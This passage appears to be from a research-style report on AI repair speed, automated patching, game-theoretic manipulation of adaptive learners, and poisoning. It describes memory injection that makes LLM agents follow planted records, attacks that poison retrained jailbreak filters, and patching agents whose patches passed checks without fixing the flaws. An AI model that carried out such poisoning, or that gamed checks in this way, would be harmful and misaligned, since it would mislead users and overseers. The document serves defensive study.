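A software developer can check a repair by running the program. The input that crashed it should no longer do so, and the program should still pass its ordinary tests. In the 2016 final, each service's author supplied a generator that could produce thousands of these tests.

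Passing these checks does not guarantee that a patch is correct. Zhang and colleagues gave two language-model agents the planted flaws from the 2025 final and an input that triggered each one. Two reviewers then examined the patches that had passed every automatic check, and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches limited the number of steps a program could take without correcting the mistake that caused an endless loop. Another prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

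Zhang and colleagues report that 83.8% of Atlantis's patches were correct, compared with only 23.3% for the least accurate competing system they discuss. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 repair tasks and found that checking only whether a patch stopped the original crash overstated the number of correct patches by a factor of 1.83. This implies that about 45% of the patches that passed the check were wrong.

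The speed at which machines patch software is only a rough guide to how fast anyone could repair a model, because a repaired blind spot is harder to check than a repaired software flaw. Someone can replay a lost game to see whether KataGo now saves its ring of stones, just as they can rerun an input that crashed a program. But no set of tests defines the right judgement for every Go position. KataGo's repairs stopped the original attacker from winning, and only a newly trained attacker showed how much of the weakness remained. Repairs to language models are harder still to check, because a Go game has a clear winner, while whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Developers usually leave that judgement to another model, which may have blind spots of its own.

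### AI agents attacking and defending at once

Some newer experiments have returned to the 2016 format, in which each side attacks and defends at the same time. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of AI agents on a commercial training platform. The two teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each team used one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 to attack the other's computer and a second copy to defend its own.

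The table counts both teams in every match, for a total of 46.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the rival's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also had no intrusion at any time | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did much better than attackers when success meant patching one flaw, but the difference was not statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their services available. Defending agents often disrupted those services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

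Most of the computers, 33 of 46, had no intrusion, although the 15.2% is easily misread as meaning otherwise. In 26 of those 33 cases, the defender had either failed to patch anything or disrupted a service, so the computer was safe largely because the attacker failed. The defenders also started with full control of their computers, while the attackers knew only a network address, so the rates don't show whether attacking or defending is harder in general.

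People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and 15 minutes was too short for many multi-step attacks. Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, also worked for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) gives only a summary of another experiment, in which defenders that monitored and responded in real time cut attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup.

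Sharing information between attack and defense seems to help. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues at the same company had a language model turn an agent's activity log into a map of possible attack routes. A program then calculated which routes mattered most. Teams whose attacker and defender shared one map won 52.4% of matches in one exercise, compared with 28.6% for teams with no map. In another, they won 55%, compared with 15% for teams whose attacker and defender had separate maps. A defender can use what its own attacker learns, much as Mechanical Phish would have done best by patching the services it had learned to attack.

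Attacking agents have improved a great deal since those matches. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes its December test of two OpenAI models. Running without their cyber safeguards, the models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, though the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

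No one was defending the network in the test described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The paper notes that a setup error also gave the model a head start, and that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A defender who detected the intrusion within an hour would have had time to respond, but the test could not show whether the model would have avoided detection or found another route after a patch.

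### Are software flaws sparse or dense?

Fast repair helps most if it leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether it does. The answer depends on whether flaws are *sparse*, so that each repair removes a noticeable share of them, or *dense*, so that a repair barely affects what an attacker will find next.

Suppose an attacker and a defender each find 25 flaws at random in the same program, and the defender fixes the 25 it found. The defender will have fixed about half of the attacker's finds if the program has 50 flaws, but probably none of them if it has 10,000. Real searchers tend to notice the same obvious flaws, so a defender should do somewhat better than this.

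Two early studies reached different conclusions. Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) found no clear evidence that years of finding and fixing flaws had made software better. *Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, studied OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Of the 140 vulnerabilities that people reported over seven and a half years, 62% were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, as expected if fewer remained, but it took more than two and a half years for people to report half of them.

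Brumley describes a scan in which an earlier version of Mayhem spent about five minutes on each of 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system. It found 13,875 new bugs, or roughly one for every three programs. Only 250 of its results, about one for every 150 programs, would have let an attacker take control of a command line. Bugs can therefore be common while those most useful to an attacker are much rarer, at least among the bugs a quick search can find.

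In the 2016 final, every service had a planted flaw, but rivals proved flaws in fewer than a quarter of the services. The machines were not good enough to find more, so the low rate of attack was a misleading measure of how vulnerable the services were. Better attackers would have made early patching more worthwhile.

Language models have continued to find flaws in widely used software. Zhang and colleagues count 25 previously unknown flaws that the systems found in ten projects during the 2025 final. DARPA then offered bonuses to finalists who used their systems on other important open-source software. The finalists had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

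These totals show that earlier searches had missed many flaws, but not how many are left. A better test would be to search the same program repeatedly with the same effort, fixing everything found each time, and see whether the number of new flaws falls. Another method compares two independent searches. If each finds 20 flaws and 10 are in both, the total is probably around 40, because each search found half of the other's flaws and so probably about half of all of them. If only one is in both, the estimate rises to 400.

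Of the 18 real flaws in DARPA's initial count, maintainers had independently found and fixed one. The small overlap is slight evidence that many flaws remained, though DARPA does not say how hard the maintainers had been looking.

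## Can an opponent exploit the adaptation itself?

Libratus repaired its own strategy every night but made almost no attempt to exploit the professionals' mistakes. As Brown and Sandholm explain, "trying to exploit the opponent opens up oneself to being exploited". A program that adapts to its opponent bases part of its play on how the opponent behaves, so an opponent who understands this can change their behavior to influence the program.

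Even a program that does not adapt can become easier to exploit if its developers tune it against an opponent that never adjusts. Before the match, Libratus's developers tried removing rarely used actions from the later rounds of its blueprint. This improved the blueprint's result against Baby Tartanian8 by 26 thousandths of a big blind per hand, though the margins of error were large. It also made the blueprint more predictable and therefore more exploitable. Baby Tartanian8 could not take advantage of that, but the professionals might have, and the developers left the change out of the version used in the match.

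### Teaching a learner the wrong lesson

In a simple example, a learner plays repeated rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It chooses at random for ten rounds, then plays whichever move would have earned the most against all the opponent's moves so far. The opponent plays rock until the learner shifts to paper, plays rock once more to confirm the shift, and then switches to scissors.

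| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Rock | At random | 0 on average |
| 11–12 | Rock | Paper | −2 |
| 13–18 | Scissors | Paper | +6 |
| Total | | | +4 |

After the opponent has played rock twelve times, paper would have earned 12 points and rock none. Each time the opponent then plays scissors, paper's total falls by one and rock's rises by one, so the learner keeps playing paper, and losing, for six rounds until the totals are equal. If the learner had kept choosing at random, the opponent would have averaged zero.

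Sandholm has called this the "get taught and exploited" problem. Gathering more evidence before acting makes the problem worse here. If the learner had watched 100 rounds of rock instead of ten, the same trick would have earned the opponent 49 points. An opponent who knew the exact rule could do even better. The learner's choices after the opening rounds aren't random, so the opponent could calculate each one and win every time.

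Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare such an opponent to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. They studied learners that respond only to how often the opponent has made each move. They measure deception by how much more an opponent can earn than it would by announcing a fixed, possibly random, strategy and keeping to it. This bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds in some games and is zero in others, such as those where one of the learner's options is best whatever the opponent does.

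### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A learner can limit the damage by acting only partly on what it believes. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 point if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the learner believes that the opponent always shows heads. If the learner shows heads 75% of the time, it gains an average of 0.5 points per round when the belief is right and loses an average of 0.5 when the opponent always shows tails. If it shows heads every time, both the gain and the loss rise to 1. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that a learner cannot increase what it can gain from a correct belief without increasing what it can lose from a false one.

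One way round this is for the player to risk only what it has already won. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, worked out when a player can do this and still average at least as well as an equilibrium strategy guarantees. They had earlier conjectured that it was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The opponent must make a kind of mistake called a gift, which is play that does worse against some equilibrium strategy than the opponent's best reply would. The player keeps a running total of its gains from gifts and departs from equilibrium only as far as that total covers the possible loss.

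In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is not a gift, because every strategy averages zero against the equilibrium strategy. So even after a thousand rocks, a learner has nothing it can safely risk.

In a variant of the game, the opponent has a fourth move that loses a point to everything. If the opponent uses it three times while the learner plays the equilibrium strategy, the learner has a budget of 3 points. The learner can then play paper for three rounds and, even if it meets scissors each time, finish with the zero that equilibrium play would have guaranteed. If it meets rock first, the budget rises to 4. The budget counts average winnings against the opponent's choices, so lucky cards in poker don't add to it.

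The original method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini adapted it for approximate strategies, but their version guarantees only that the player does no worse than its starting strategy would against a perfect opponent. If the starting strategy could lose heavily, so could the adapted one. Ten years after his paper with Sandholm, Ganzfried still described the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited" (*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025).

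### What no-regret learning guarantees

A system can also use a learning rule that works reasonably well against any sequence of moves. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single option throughout the contest. For a *no-regret* learner, regret per round shrinks towards zero as the contest gets longer, whatever the opponent does. Such rules usually favour options that have done well but still choose partly at random.

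In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that does nearly as well in the long run as the best single move, played every round, cannot keep losing at a constant rate. Whatever the opponent plays, one move wins, one loses and one ties. The totals for always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors therefore sum to zero, so the best of them cannot be negative.

An opponent can still gain something before the averages settle. Earlier work found that an opponent who knows the learner's rule can make a total gain that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, showed that random errors in the learner's information do not necessarily prevent this, even if the learner adjusts more slowly over time. This manipulation matters most in short contests because the average gain per round shrinks as the contest goes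 on. If the total gain were exactly the square root of the number of rounds, it would be 10 points after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

The guarantee is much weaker when one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) give an example in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. A slightly simplified version has the payoffs below, with the opponent's first in each pair.

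| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the opponent announced a fixed strategy and the learner gave its best reply, the opponent could earn no more than 0 per round. If the opponent played Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply would be Middle, and the opponent would lose 2. If the opponent played Bottom less often, it wouldn't profit from the learner playing Right.

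Suppose instead that the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that chooses the option with the highest total so far. In the first half, Left builds up a total of 50, so the learner plays Left and the opponent earns about zero. Over the next 50 rounds, Left loses its lead. Middle is still far behind at −450, so the learner switches to Right for the last 450 rounds. The opponent earns 2 points in each of those rounds, or about 900 in all.

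The learner ends with about 0 points. Always playing Middle or Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −450, so the learner has no regret even though the opponent controlled its behaviour throughout. However, in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it 450 points.

A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, counts such misses by asking whether the learner would have done better by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first. Deng and colleagues proved that an opponent cannot beat the announced-strategy benchmark by a constant amount per round against a learner that meets this standard. The same limit holds if the learner has only two options or if the payoffs always sum to a constant, as in poker and Go, so their manipulation does not work in those games. The manipulation also assumes a long contest, an opponent who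 knows the payoffs, and a learner that nearly always picks the option with the highest total payoff when one is clearly ahead, as several popular no-regret rules do.

Finding the best manipulation can be extremely hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that when the payoffs need not sum to zero, no efficient method can always come close to the best plan, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard turns out to be easy. Ahmadi and colleagues proved a similar result for a learner that always picks the option with the highest total, even in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But these results offer little protection, because they concern the best possible plan in the hardest games. An opponent can do well with a simpler plan, as the one in the rock-paper-scissors example did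 without a computer.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a way to extort an opponent when the game repeats indefinitely. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs.

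For example, an extortioner can ensure that its average payoff above 1 is three times the other player's. One strategy that does this sets the chance of cooperating according to the previous round:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated
- 7/26 if only the other player cooperated
- zero if both defected

Against this strategy, a player who always defects ends up earning 1 per round. If the player always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so the player averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. An adapting player that seeks only to raise its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully. The extortioner earns more as the player learns, and ends up with more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

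The result assumes that the adapting player treats the extortioner as a fixed part of its environment. A player who expects the extortioner to give in eventually can defect, which lowers the player's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. In laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. Extortion did better than a generous strategy when the game was long and people knew they were facing a computer. In the end, more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

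Extortion works less well in a population where everyone adapts. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) found that these strategies evolve into less coercive ones. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes responding with "unbending" strategies, which make the extortioner adapt instead.

### Poisoned updates

In these games, the opponent can influence the learner only by playing. An attacker can more directly influence a system that learns from outside data by deliberately corrupting that data, which is called *poisoning*. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that attackers can steer some algorithms that learn which of several options gives the highest reward by altering a small amount of the reward data.

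In an early example, Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the mail its users receive (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008). By controlling 1% of the training messages, they could train it to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so that it blocked too much legitimate mail to be useful.

Rapid repair of language-model filters could have a similar weakness. Peng and colleagues retrained a filter on imitations of a single successful jailbreak. If an attacker planted jailbreaks that closely resembled ordinary requests, the retrained filter might start refusing the ordinary requests too. The developer could loosen the filter to compensate, but more real attacks would then get through. Their experiment did not test this kind of attack.

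Some image-recognition models adapt during use, for instance to fog or a new camera, using the whole batch of images they are processing. Tong Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that a few malicious images in a batch can make such a model misclassify other, unaltered images. The attack would not work on a frozen model that judged each image separately.

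Francesco Croce and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested several image-recognition defenses that adjust to each input during use. None was significantly better than a fixed defense against attacks designed to account for the adjustment. Some weakened the underlying model, and all needed more computation during use.

An attacker can poison a language-model agent through its stored notes without changing its weights. Shen Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, planted false records in agents' memories using only requests that any user could send. The agents later retrieved these records and followed them when handling other users' requests. The attack depended on users sharing one memory. Giving each user a separate memory would keep false records from reaching other users, but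 a correction learned from one user would then not protect the others.

An adapting system can also harm itself without any false data. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* describes how an agent that learns to exploit one opponent can fit its behaviour so closely to that opponent that other opponents can exploit it more easily. Libratus's developers had the same danger in mind, but here it arises in a system that learns by training.

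### When repairs cause forgetting

Opponents can also take advantage of forgetting, because an exploit that a repair once blocked may start working again. Libratus was largely safe from this, because each night's repairs left most of its existing strategy unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so training it to handle one can change its behaviour in others. In the nine-round Go experiment, for example, the repairs reduced the network's general strength.

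Deliberate forgetting can help a learner adapt faster. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors learner considers only the last twelve rounds. After twelve rocks, each scissors also pushes an old rock out of its memory, so paper loses its lead after four rounds instead of six. If the learner had watched 100 rocks before acting, it would lose four rounds instead of 51.

But an opponent can repeatedly exploit a learner with a short memory in the same way. Ahmadi and colleagues found that an opponent can always secure at least a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff against such a learner by repeating a short cycle of moves. If the learner has unlimited memory, in some games no short cycle comes close to the best possible payoff.

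A developer can reduce forgetting in a neural network by continuing to train it on old attacks, as KataGo's project and Tseng and colleagues did. This slows each new repair or leaves less training for everything else, and the problem grows with every attack added.

### Safeguards and their cost in speed

The most reliable safeguard is to make only repairs that work against every opponent. The professionals could influence which bet sizes Libratus computed responses to, but they could not corrupt its main repairs with misleading bets. At worst, they could waste a night's computing on a size they never meant to use again. The program gave up some possible winnings for this safety, and each response took hours to compute.

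Safety can also reduce performance. Brown and Sandholm note that safe methods for recalculating part of a poker hand, which guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one, had existed for three years before Libratus. Developers had not used these methods in practice because they did substantially worse in direct matches, as the guarantee made their play too cautious. Libratus relaxed the guarantee slightly to play better.

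A system that tries to exploit its opponents can wait for strong evidence. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) proposes a program that starts by observing and departs from equilibrium only if a statistical test finds that the opponent's play is far from it. Small deviations take many rounds to detect. If an opponent plays rock half the time instead of a third, a standard test needs about 65 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the opponent plays rock 36% of the time, the test needs about 2,500. Testing protects against reading too much into chance, as the professionals may have done against Libratus, but an opponent can still set a false pattern on purpose, since any such test would detect constant rock as a real deviation.

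*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to several kinds of opponent. When it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a policy meant to enforce a fair outcome, so that opponents have no reason to exploit it. This deterrent works only if the game continues long enough for the punishment to outweigh what the opponent has already gained.

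A developer whose system retrains on live data can hold back each update while people or other programs inspect it. If a product updates every five hours, as Cursor's can, a 24-hour hold increases the repair time from five hours to 29. If opponents find one weakness a day, the average number open at any time would rise from 0.2 to 1.2. The hold would be worthwhile if a poisoned update could do more harm than having six times as many weaknesses open.

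Inspecting new training data can miss poisoning with a narrow aim. Nelson and colleagues tested a check that measured how training on each new message would affect a spam filter's accuracy on known mail, and rejected messages that lowered it. The check stopped their broad attack but failed against one meant to block a particular future message, because that attack had little effect on the mail used for testing. Broader tests would catch more, but they take longer.

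If a bad update gets through anyway, the developer can go back to an earlier version. This is fast if someone has kept the old version and knows when the problem began, but it also removes every good repair made since. With an update every five hours, a developer who discovers the poisoning after three days would have to undo about 14 updates, which could reopen weaknesses that opponents already know how to exploit. An attacker might even cause visible damage to force this rollback. Retraining without the suspect data preserves the good repairs but takes longer. Libratus's developers could probably have deleted one faulty response and kept the rest, but this isn't possible with a neural network because its responses share the same weights.
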